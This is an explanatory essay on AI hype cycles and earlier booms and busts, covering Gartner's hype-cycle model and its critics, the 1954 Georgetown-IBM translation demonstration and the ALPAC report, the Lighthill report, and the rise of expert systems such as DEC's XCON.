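# Hype cycles around large language models, public fatigue, and the lessons of earlier AI booms

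## What hype, hype cycles, AI winters and AI fatigue are

Artificial intelligence (AI) has gone through several periods in which money, press attention and confident forecasts ran well ahead of what the programs could do. Disappointment followed, and in some cases research funding collapsed. The current period began in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone with a web browser could use. By 2026, surveys of Americans found that use of AI and dislike of it were both rising, which is puzzling because people usually stop using products they dislike.

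ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A program that does this well enough can also answer questions, write and code. An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The same model can do very well at one task and badly at a similar one, so an impressive demonstration and an absurd mistake may both be genuine, and enthusiasts and sceptics can both find examples to support their views.

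Hype means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence available at the time, even if they later prove true. Fosdick (1992), in *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, describes how trade papers in the early 1980s kept announcing the "Year of UNIX" when the operating system still lacked much of what businesses needed. Vendors responded to the publicity by adding the missing parts, and by the end of the decade UNIX suited business well, but it had not won the market share its promoters predicted. The announcements were hype when they appeared, even though they helped bring about some of what they claimed. Overclaiming means saying that a system can do more than the evidence shows, and underclaiming means saying that it can do less, often by citing old models or isolated failures.

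An AI boom is a period when investment in AI and attention to it rise quickly. An AI winter, a phrase from the 1980s, is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply after a boom. Some definitions, including the one in Pitkäranta and Hyvönen's *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (2025), also include a fall in progress, but the paper's own findings count against this. It puts sixteen published charts of AI's history on one scale from +10 (summer) to −10 (winter), and the charts generally show 1995 to 2010 as a winter. Yet in the second half of that period, researchers were busy with the Semantic Web, a plan to label web pages so that software could reason about them. Funding for work called "AI" and interest in it can therefore fall while work that belongs to the field continues under another name.

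Backlash is active opposition to AI or to the companies that sell it, such as lawsuits, protests and votes against data centres. Many people who are tired of AI, or have a low opinion of it, never do any of these things.

### Four reactions that get confused

"AI fatigue" can mean being tired of hearing about AI or being worn out from using it. The first comes from repeated exposure through news, advertisements and new assistant buttons in programs that didn't need them. The second comes from work such as checking output that looks right but may be wrong, or supervising several agents at once. A person can have one without the other. For example, a clerk who never reads technology news may be worn out by the AI tool her employer chose.

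People also tend to group fear of AI and disbelief in it together as "negative attitudes", although the two rest on nearly opposite beliefs. People who fear AI expect it to do a great deal, such as take jobs or slip out of human control, while disbelievers expect it to do little and suspect the companies of selling a trick. News that a machine has proved a hard mathematical theorem should therefore worry the first group more and weaken the second group's case. One person can still hold both views about different matters, for example by thinking a chatbot's advice is worthless while worrying that a manager will replace her with the chatbot anyway.

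The puzzle of 2026 looks less strange when exhaustion, fear and disbelief are considered separately. More use can plausibly increase exhaustion, and also fear, since users see for themselves what the programs can do. Only disbelief should decline with use. Many people also use AI because an employer or a competitor leaves them little choice. A survey that measures only whether people feel positive or negative about AI cannot distinguish these cases.

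### Gartner's curve, stage by stage

The best-known model of hype is the hype cycle, introduced in 1995 by Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the American technology research and advisory firm Gartner. Fosdick had published a "hype curve" in 1992, which showed a technology's publicity and its usefulness to companies as separate lines, with the publicity coming first. He complains that Gartner adopted the idea, often without crediting him. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) mentions him as one of several people who had noticed that hype comes before maturity.

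Gartner's hype cycle curve rises steeply, drops, then climbs gently and levels off. It starts with the Technology Trigger, now called the Innovation Trigger, when a breakthrough, public demonstration or press release attracts attention, usually before anyone can buy a usable product. Press coverage then pushes the technology up to the Peak of Inflated Expectations. By this point many small vendors are entering the market, the first products are expensive and hard to use, and most companies watch without buying. Linden and Fenn cite Bluetooth headsets, which cost $200 in 2002, though they expected the chip inside to cost about $5 eventually.

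In the Trough of Disillusionment, some early trials fail publicly, reporters lose interest except for the occasional cautionary tale, and vendors merge or go out of business. The surviving vendors keep improving their products in response to early customers' complaints. The Slope of Enlightenment follows, as more companies learn where the technology helps and where it doesn't. Linden and Fenn estimate that adoption at the start of this stage is often well under 5 per cent of the potential market. The Plateau of Productivity begins at around 30 per cent, when cautious companies also start buying. The hype later disappears because the technology has become too common to attract excited coverage.

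The time a technology takes to pass through the hype cycle varies. In 2003 Linden and Fenn gave five to eight years for an ordinary technology and one or two decades for a "long-fuse" one. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) gives three to five years as typical and adds that some technologies "fall off along the way". The advice to companies has stayed much the same, which is that they should not buy or ignore a technology because of whether it is in fashion.

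### Where the trough comes from

Linden and Fenn put the trough down to human attitudes, and Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe the arithmetic behind it. The hype cycle merges a bell-shaped curve of expectation, which rises quickly and collapses, with an S-shaped curve of maturity, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. Added together, they give

$$H(t) = A\,e^{-(t-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)} + \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

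where *t* is time in years. In the bell, *A* is the height of the excitement, *μ* the year in which it peaks and *σ* its spread. In the S-curve, *L* is the level at which the technology finally settles, *t*₀ the year in which it is halfway there and *k* the speed of the climb.

Take invented numbers. Excitement peaks at 10 points in year 2 with a spread of one year (*A* = 10, *μ* = 2, *σ* = 1). The technology will eventually be worth 8 points and gets halfway in year 6 (*L* = 8, *t*₀ = 6, *k* = 1). Rounded to one decimal, the result is:

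| Year | Expectation | Maturity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

The sum reaches its lowest point, about 1.9, after roughly four and a half years, when excitement is falling as fast as maturity is growing (about 1.2 points a year each). By then it has lost four fifths of its peak value. The trough forms because excitement fades before the technology becomes useful. The technology never gets worse, and its maturity grows tenfold between year 2 and the bottom of the trough.

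The depth of the trough depends on the timing. If the technology is halfway to maturity in year 3 instead of year 6, the sum peaks a little above 12, dips to 7 and settles at 8, which hardly counts as disillusionment. If *L* is zero, because the technology never becomes useful, the sum falls to zero and stays there. The curve ends above zero only because whoever draws it chose a positive *L*, and nobody knows the value of *L* in the middle of a boom.

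Another weakness of the addition is that excitement and maturity have no common unit. Gartner labelled the vertical axis "visibility" in 2003 and now labels it "expectations", but a technology can be very visible while people expect little of it. Sasaki (2015), in *Simulating Hype Cycle Curves with Mathematical Functions*, fitted the curve to 4,772 articles from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei on three business technologies. He sorted the articles into a hype stage and an implementation stage, fitted a curve to each and joined the stages end to end. The result explained more than 97 per cent of the variation. But he had assumed the two stages in advance, and his final function, a polynomial of degree nine, could fit almost any shape, so the method cannot show that hype cycles exist.

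### How often technologies follow the curve

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, tested the model. They chose three of the 46 technologies on Gartner's energy and utility charts from 2003 to 2009: tidal power, solar photovoltaics and a process that turns coal into gas before burning it. For each, they counted news articles and internet searches and compared the counts with Gartner's method. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize" the approach and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. Three technologies from one sector are a small sample, but Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) then looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and again found mismatches with what the firm had reported.

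Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, made the broadest early count in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), which reviews Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies. More than 200 technologies had appeared on the charts, and only a few had moved along the curve, according to Techrecipe's *8 Lessons Learned from Analyzing Technology Advances in 20 Years*. Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", as quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*. He says the cycle seems typical because people remember the technologies that were overhyped and then succeeded. Gerard, another critic, points to entries that vanish from one chart to the next, and to the smartphone, which appeared on the Slope of Enlightenment in 2006 without having appeared at a peak.

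The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work with numerical estimates. Perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not come back. If "coming back" means reaching wide use, the two estimates together imply that only about half of all technologies enter the trough. Cloud computing and social media grew without a slump, while Web3 and home 3D printing went through euphoria and a slump and have not yet recovered.

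Outside Gartner's data, Rantanen's *Hype cycle detection for certain waste management technologies* (2016) examined 16 technologies or concepts. Two strongly resembled the hype cycle curve in the United States and two others did in Germany, but none did in both countries. If the curve described something about a technology itself, a technology that matched it in one country should also match it in the other.

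None of these counts is very firm. Mullany and The Economist both relied on Gartner's placements, which rest on its analysts' judgement, and *Quantifying the Hype Cycle* (Choi and Geum, 2025) starts from the model's lack of a quantitative foundation. Still, none of the counts found that technologies usually follow the full curve.

Gartner has a partial answer, since its analysts never claimed that every technology follows the cycle. Linden and Fenn list "fast-track" technologies that skip the peak and the trough, "ghosts" that work but that too few people want, "phoenixes" that move repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment, and others that go extinct early or are absorbed into other products. These categories are sensible as description, but they leave almost no technology whose history could count against the model. They also fit poorly with Linden and Fenn's statement that most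 technologies "will inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment.

The better defence is that the curve is a rough guide for managers. Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022) quotes Fenn as saying it "was really an observation we were seeing with technology". A manager who knows the curve may be slower to rush into buying a technology or dropping it, and Gartner's advice not to buy because of fashion is sound even without the curve. Its advice about holding on to a disappointing technology is weaker than it sounds. That decision depends on the technology's chance of recovery, which is about four in ten if The Economist's estimate is right. Gartner also claims much more than a rough guide when its marketing offers clients "an objective map".

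AI fits the hype cycle badly. Linden and Fenn classed it as a phoenix and as a long-fuse technology, one that attracts a science-fiction fascination far ahead of its real abilities. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen treat it as many technologies, each with its own cycle, so that one can be booming while another is out of favour. Software agents are their best example. In 1996 Hyacinth Nwana, a leading researcher on agents, warned that companies that did not invest in them might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later he and a co-author wrote that expectations had been too high. In December 2024 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, predicted that agents would take over the logic of ordinary business software.

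The curve is also hard to read while events are still unfolding. In August 2024, *The AI hype is ending* (Kovanovic, 2024) described generative AI as following Gartner's path and suggested that it might now become useful. The same month, The Economist noted that shares of the Western firms driving AI had dropped by 10 per cent since July and that only 5.1 per cent of American companies used AI to produce goods or services. Spending on AI then kept rising for two years. Gartner's thresholds would place AI barely at the foot of the slope by company use, but near the plateau by the public's mass use of ChatGPT. The vertical axis also measures only one quantity, so the chart cannot show a technology that people use more but like less.

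### Why exaggeration pays

Fosdick, an industry analyst himself, drew on experience to explain why sensible people keep producing hype when it so often ends badly. The trade press needs headlines. Analysts earn more from a flashy talk about trends than from a solid one about a product that thousands of companies already use, and some own shares in what they praise. Vendors have to use the latest vocabulary or lose sales, and engineers tend to believe that whatever they are working on will replace everything else. When he organised conferences, he found that speakers either charged a fee or appeared for free because they had something to sell.

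Self-interest explains why people make large claims. The sociology of expectations, which studies how shared beliefs about the future shape technology in the present, examines why other people act on them. Shi and Herniman (2023) review this research in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*. At an early stage a technology has little performance to measure, so decisions rest on statements about what it will do. A promise gives people who don't know each other a common point of reference, so an investor, a supplier and a ministry can each commit money on the assumption that the others will. It also creates what the researcher Konrad describes as a protected space, in which a project can continue for some time without yet supporting itself. A bold forecast brings more of these benefits than a modest and accurate one.

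The funder then writes the promise into a target, the laboratory hires people to meet it, and competitors announce the same goal so as not to look slow. Everyone comes to take for granted what began as a hope, and backing down would look like failure. The roboticist Hans Moravec saw this among American AI researchers who depended on military money in the 1970s. They had delivered less than they promised, but they felt unable to promise less in the next proposal than in the last one, so they promised more.

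Members of a group united by shared expectations can also lose faith in them at the same time. Shi and Herniman, again following Konrad, name several possible causes: a project's results may contradict the promise, a competing technology may start to look better, or the financial markets may turn. In the last two cases the technology may be no worse than before, so a sudden loss of faith in it is poor evidence of what it can do.

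## Two official reviews that cut funding: machine translation in 1966 and British AI in 1973

In 1964, American agencies asked an outside committee whether machine translation was worth what they were spending on it. In 1972, Britain's research council asked a mathematician from outside the field a similar question about AI in general. Both reviews were discouraging, and researchers in both fields then found it much harder to get funding.

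### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954 IBM invited reporters to its New York headquarters to watch a computer translate Russian into English. The operator, who knew no Russian, typed Russian sentences in Roman letters, and seconds later a printer printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Most of the public had never heard of a computer doing anything except arithmetic.

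The idea came from Leon Dostert, who had organised simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials and now ran the language institute at Georgetown University. He went to the first conference on machine translation, in 1952, as a sceptic and left thinking that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. His colleague Paul Garvin handled the Russian, and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program. The program used six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings.

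Sources differ on how many sentences the machine translated. IBM's press release gave "more than sixty", Garvin later printed 49, and the newspapers quoted only twelve between them. Hutchins combined the surviving lists in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* and counted 65, some of which differ by only a word or two.

The rules used number codes attached to dictionary entries. The Russian preposition *o*, for example, can mean "about" or "of", and its entry carried the code 141. When the machine reached that code, it went back to look for a 241 or a 242. If it found 241 it printed "about", and if it found 242 it printed "of". The entry for *nauka* (science) carried 242, so *nauka o* came out as "science of". Other words were distinguished by spelling. "Coal" and "angle" share the stem *ugl-*, but in the demonstration sentences "coal" appeared as *uglya* and "angle" as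 *ugla*. Garvin could make such codes work because he knew in advance which sentences the machine would translate.

Headlines included "Robot brain translates Russian into King's English" and "Polyglot brainchild". Dostert forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might be translating in important fields of several languages, and that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. A New York Herald Tribune reporter went further and promised a machine that would correctly understand "taxied" and "apron" in a sentence about a woman who parks her plane and goes home to do housework. Hutchins found this prediction in no other newspaper and suspects the reporter made it up.

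Dostert had also been careful in places. He called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and warned that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out. IBM's press release mentioned that translating even this small part of the two languages had taken two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile. Few reporters used that detail, although it was the best clue to the difficulties ahead.

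### Why word meaning defeated the method

By the mid-1960s several groups had machine translation systems that could attempt ordinary scientific prose. The US Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reviewed them, printed samples of four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. The Russian word for "cell" also means "cage", and the word for "tissue" also means "fabric", so the US Air Force's system turned the cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". Another system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs, literally "little sea pigs", as "the maritime piglets".

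The Bunker-Ramo Corporation's system avoided such errors by printing the alternatives and leaving the choice to the reader, so the onions in the experiment appeared as "onion/bow". One sentence of its output offers two options in six places, four in a seventh and five in an eighth, which makes 2⁶ × 4 × 5 = 1,280 possible sentences. A human reader who knows the article's subject rejects nearly all of them at once, because biologists would be sending seeds into space, not bows.

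The machines had no such knowledge. Enlarging the dictionary to fix this also adds new meanings for old words, which create more chances for error. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1964 that the work had run into "a semantic barrier" and that adequate translation would have to wait for a machine that could "understand" the text.

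### What ALPAC measured and recommended

The National Academy of Sciences set up ALPAC in April 1964 on behalf of the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it.

The members agreed early on that an agency could justify paying for language research either because the science was important or because the work would soon save money or meet a need. They concluded that most of the existing work was justified on practical grounds, and judged it on that basis.

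The main evidence on quality in ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) is a reading test by the American Institutes for Research. Readers received the same Russian documents in a human translation, in raw machine output, or in machine output corrected by an editor ("post-edited"). The table shows how far the two machine-output groups fell short of readers of the human translation.

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
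|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Editing restored most of the lost accuracy, but in the earth sciences it barely improved comprehension. It also cancelled out the savings. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for its edited machine translations. Outside contractors charged $33, and a government service that used freelance translators charged $16 per 1,000 English words. That service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days, while the Air Force's system took an average of 109 days per document.

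The committee also found no shortage of translators, and saw no sense in meeting "some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation". The freelance service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The federal government was spending roughly $13 million a year on translation, and had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related work.

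Their nine recommendations covered better ways to judge translations, faster human translation, reference works, and computer aids for translators. They had been impressed by a West German military agency whose computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document. Translators without the glossary took 66 per cent longer on average, and those who had it made a third fewer errors.

Pierce separately recommended $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. He wanted four or five large centres because small experiments had "proved seriously deceptive in the past". The Academy attached his statement to the published report because some feared that the report on its own would end support for this research too.

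### After ALPAC

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, credits the committee with ending substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years. But the decline had begun earlier. Projects at Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown's received no funding after 1963. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose", and Titus (1967) reported a bitter debate and so much bad publicity that the future of machine translation was uncertain.

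Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor and the spending hard to justify, but he argues that the committee was unfair. It observed that sentences from the 1954 demonstration read better than its four newer samples, but the 1954 program had been written for those sentences, while the newer systems translated unprepared text. Two of the four were still prototypes. He estimates that American research on machine translation had received closer to $12 or $13 million than $20 million. When 22 translators tried post-editing, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, eight easier and six about the same, but the committee quoted at length one man who had hated it.

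The comparison with 1954 is an unfair measure of progress, but it is a good warning about demonstrations because it shows how much of the early success came from choosing which sentences to translate. The committee itself called those early results "deceptively encouraging".

The committee's more serious mistake was to measure the market by what government readers of Russian needed at existing prices. It knew that demand for one programme's translations was five times what the programme could supply, but did not accept this as evidence of a shortage, arguing that people will always want more of anything free. Decades later, web translators made rough translation free, and people used it for foreign news, shopping and messages to relatives, none of which would have justified hiring a translator.

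Customers also began using rough machine translation sooner than the committee expected. One of the committee's four garbled samples came from a company run by Peter Toma, a former member of the Georgetown project, and was probably produced by a forerunner of his later system SYSTRAN. The Air Force adopted SYSTRAN in 1970 and the European Commission in 1976. Readers could tolerate odd English when they only wanted to know whether a document was worth translating properly.

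ALPAC was close to the truth on the technical question. Translation good enough for general use took several more decades. From the 1990s researchers increasingly replaced hand-written rules with programs that learned from large collections of translated text, and in the 2010s they turned to neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units whose strengths adjust during training. LLMs now translate well even though they weren't built specifically for it. Pierce had listed the size of the available collection of text among the things that small experiments got wrong, but he was thinking of linguists testing grammars, and nobody on the committee foresaw how much scale would matter for translation.

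The members thought it wise to "press forward undaunted, in the name of science", and they quoted Yngve's conviction that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible. They never wrote that machine translation was impossible, but the public and other scientists came away believing that it was hopeless. Hutchins recalls that for years an interest in it was almost shameful. Dostert had exaggerated the prospects of machine translation, and people now underestimated them, often because they took doubts about its near future to mean that it would never work.

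### Lighthill's three categories

By the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council, which funded most university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The largest group, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh, was pressing for an expensive American computer. The Council's chairman commissioned a report from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who had never worked in AI. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, finished in July 1972, and called the report a "highly personal view".

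The independence of Lighthill's report is open to doubt. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), which draws on work by the historian Jon Agar, reports that the Council was worried about costs and gave Lighthill quite a strong steer. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, writes more bluntly in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the Council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. The steer does not make Lighthill's arguments wrong, but it helps explain which part of the field he attacked.

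The Council published his survey together with replies in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*. Lighthill sorted AI into categories A, B and C. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines that replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, recognising speech or assembling products. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. He put everything between them into category B, and said the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Category B included machines that coordinate a hand with a camera, programs that play chess, and programs that converse about a small artificial world.

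Automation and brain research each had a clear purpose and could be judged against neighbouring fields. Lighthill thought the bridge between them was worth funding only if it helped the other two, and he concluded that it did not. Even automation had to compete with ordinary engineering. One British company had used conventional control methods to build an automatic aircraft landing system, and had satisfied the regulator that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. The AI programs that did succeed did so because their developers had supplied large amounts of expert knowledge about one narrow subject. One example was DENDRAL, which inferred chemical structures from laboratory measurements.

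### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's general explanation for the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs solved problems by trying sequences of steps until one reached the goal. If there are *n* options at each step and the solution takes *r* steps, the number of sequences is

$$N = n^r$$

If a program has ten options at each of six steps, it has a million sequences to check, which takes one second at a million checks a second. With twelve steps there are a trillion sequences, and the same computer needs about eleven and a half days. A computer a thousand times faster would cut that to about 17 minutes, but in one second it could still search only nine steps instead of six. Faster hardware therefore only slightly increases the number of steps a program can search by brute force, and real problems can have far more than ten options at each step.

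The usual remedy was a heuristic, a rule of thumb for choosing which options a program should try. If a heuristic leaves only three of the ten options at each step, the twelve-step problem shrinks to 3¹² = 531,441 sequences, which take about half a second to check. Lighthill accepted that this helped but objected that the rules came from people, so the intelligence in a chess program, for example, was mostly that of whoever had written its method of scoring positions. Chess programs also still played only at the level of an English county club player.

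Lighthill treated one piece of work as a serious challenge to his argument. Terry Winograd at MIT had written a program that discussed a simulated table of coloured blocks in ordinary English, carried out orders to move them and asked about any orders that were ambiguous. Lighthill admired it greatly, but noted that a large computer was only just sufficient for slow conversation about some blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject.

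### The replies and the television debate

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that B should stand for "basic" research. He argued that this middle category had its own scientific aim, to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, and that most of the ideas and programming languages in the other two categories had come from it. He also dismissed Lighthill's suggestion that men might build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth, on the grounds that a scientist's unconscious motives have no bearing on the value of the work.

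Sutherland replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that finding good heuristics was exactly what they were studying. He called Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could ever cope with a large body of knowledge "almost an act of faith", since nobody could know yet. He conceded that nobody could yet see how to make a program create its own heuristics.

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, made the same complaint about the categories in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He argued that a person and a computer playing chess both have to look ahead, so researchers can study looking ahead without studying brains or selling anything. He also criticized his own field, saying that too many papers showed that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions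 that proved wrong. He wished these inventors would state their hopes more cautiously.

In June 1973 the BBC broadcast a debate at the Royal Institution in London between Lighthill and three opponents: Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. McCarthy's notes for his speech, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), open by defining AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from applications and apart from people or animals. He wrote that Lighthill had not recognised this even as a proposition to refute. The two men disagreed about whether such a subject existed, which the performance of the programs could not settle.

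Lighthill made no costed recommendations and left decisions to the Council. But the British academic establishment, including the Council, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Research continued at a few universities, such as Edinburgh. The next attempt to start a large AI effort came in September 1982 and led to AI's inclusion in the government's Alvey programme for computing.

### How Lighthill's judgements have aged

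Lighthill's short-term forecasts were better than those of the enthusiasts who wrote to him. One thought an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and there was talk of machines exceeding human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill thought a general system able to learn and handle a large store of knowledge was unrealistic in the twentieth century, and he was right. McCarthy had bet £250 that chess programs would play above amateur standard by 1978, and lost when the chess master David Levy beat the best of them that year. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, it combined great speed with a scoring method devised by people, much as Lighthill had described.

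He was wrong that some goals were out of reach and that general methods led nowhere. He wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but banks and post offices had machines doing it by the 1990s. He considered the money spent on recognising ordinary speech wholly wasted, but phones now do this routinely. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It found its own heuristics, which Sutherland had said nobody knew how to make a program do. The number of possibilities still grows as *nʳ*, but programs have learned which ones to examine.

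The method behind most of this was the neural network, which Lighthill had discussed under brain research, the part he was willing to support. Neural networks became useful when people applied them to practical tasks without much concern for how real brains work, which is close to the bridge he thought would fail. His classification had no place for the applied work that made them important.

### Did a first AI winter happen?

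Many histories place a first AI winter between about 1974 and 1980, and blame it partly on Lighthill. Haigh disputes this with membership figures from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. Its special interest group on AI had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. It then grew by about 23 per cent a year, reaching 3,500 members by mid-1978. Between 1969 and 1978, the ACM itself grew by less than half. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

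During the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, later renamed DARPA, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or firm commitments to deliver results. In 1973 Congress, worried during the Vietnam War about military influence over universities, prohibited the agency from funding work with no direct military purpose. In the mid-1970s DARPA also ended a speech-recognition programme at Carnegie Mellon University worth $3 million a year. The agency had hoped for a system that could obey a pilot's spoken commands, but the one it received understood English only when the words came in a particular order.

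Hans Moravec, a young researcher at Stanford in the 1970s, blamed much of this on his colleagues' ever-larger promises, which he called a "web of increasing exaggeration". He told the writer Daniel Crevier that some people at DARPA had decided to teach researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. This is one man's recollection, but McCarthy's complaint about failed predictions supports his account of overpromising. Exaggeration cannot be the whole explanation, because the 1973 law would have hurt the laboratories even if they had promised nothing.

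The two accounts are compatible because they describe different people. Haigh accepts that any cuts fell hardest on the few famous laboratories, whose members later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile, the subject was spreading to many universities that had never had a large military contract. His membership figures don't measure how much money these newcomers had or how much research they did, since joining a society costs little. Yearly totals of spending on AI would be better evidence, but neither Haigh nor Moravec gives them.

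If an AI winter requires both funding and interest to fall sharply, the United States did not have one in the 1970s. Britain came closer, since its main funder turned away from the field for most of a decade. Haigh also doubts that an attack on one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh caused a collapse abroad, given that Congress was changing the rules for American military research in the same year. He dates the real AI winter to the collapse of the expert-systems business in the late 1980s, when the field had a commercial market to lose as well as government funding.

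## The boom and collapse of expert systems in the 1980s

Lighthill had complained in 1972 that AI programs succeeded only when their developers supplied a lot of expert knowledge about one narrow subject. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had led the work on one such program, DENDRAL, was more hopeful. He reasoned that if a program's success depended mainly on expert knowledge, a company could store the skill of its scarcest specialists in software. These programs were called expert systems, and in the 1980s they gave AI a commercial market.

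### Rules and an inference engine

An expert system keeps its knowledge separate from the program that applies it. The knowledge consists of rules of the form "if these things are true, do this". The program, a general one called the inference engine, compares the rules with the known facts, carries out a rule that fits, updates the facts and starts again.

Suppose a customer orders a computer with a disk drive, and the computer's only cabinet is full. A toy system for completing such orders could have three rules:

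1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no place yet and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
3. If a controller has no place yet and no cabinet has a free slot, add an empty cabinet.

At the start only rule 1 fits, so the engine adds a controller. Rule 3 then fits, so the engine adds a cabinet. This makes rule 2 fit, so the engine puts the controller in the new cabinet and stops, because no rule fits any more. This process is called forward chaining. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion, such as a particular infection, and looks for facts that would support it. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections, used this method.

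Builders don't have to specify the order of the steps, so in principle they can cover a new product by adding a rule and leaving the rest alone. They can also replace all the rules with ones for a different subject. Feigenbaum's group did this with MYCIN, and companies later sold such systems, without the rules, as "shells".

The people who collected the rules called themselves knowledge engineers. They interviewed a specialist, drafted rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the specialist when an answer was wrong. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional, as Haigh recounts in his Communications of the ACM column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

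### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

The most famous expert system was built for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker. DEC let customers choose the parts of their VAX computers from about 400 components, so most orders were unique. Some lacked an essential part, and others included incompatible parts. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew up assembly instructions. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this work with ordinary programs.

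In *The Formative Years*, John McDermott describes taking on the problem in December 1978 as a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. After a few days of lessons and two manuals, he wrote a prototype of about 250 rules that could handle simple orders. He then showed its output to DEC's experts, who could not list everything they knew but could spot the program's mistakes and say what it should have done. McDermott corrected the rule responsible for each mistake or split it in two. After five months of this, the program had about 750 rules, with twice as many for special cases as for the basic job.

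John McDermott called the program R1, and DEC called it XCON. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, counted 772 rules in June 1980, of which 480 concerned configuration and the rest were general knowledge needed to use them. Histories often give the 480 figure as the program's original size.

The same paper shows how XCON avoided Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. On average, three different rules could follow each rule, and a typical order took about 800 steps, so trying every sequence would mean checking 3⁸⁰⁰ possibilities, a number with 382 digits. But the conditions in the rules were nearly always specific enough to pick out a correct next step, so the program usually followed a single path to the end. It sometimes had to try several arrangements in only one subtask, placing circuit boards along a shared connection.

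In late 1979, DEC tested XCON on 50 real orders, and six experts checked the results. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than human configurers normally worked out. McDermott fixed all 12, and people at DEC expected the program to get at least 90 per cent of orders right soon afterwards. But between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups, and two of them, typing errors in the order and misunderstandings by the person reporting, were not the program's fault. The program was therefore at fault in roughly 24 per cent of orders, about the same rate as in the test. Fixing the 12 mistakes had barely helped because new orders kept involving situations that no rule covered.

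XCON improved with use. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders and was 95 to 98 per cent accurate, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a set of Middlesex University lecture notes.

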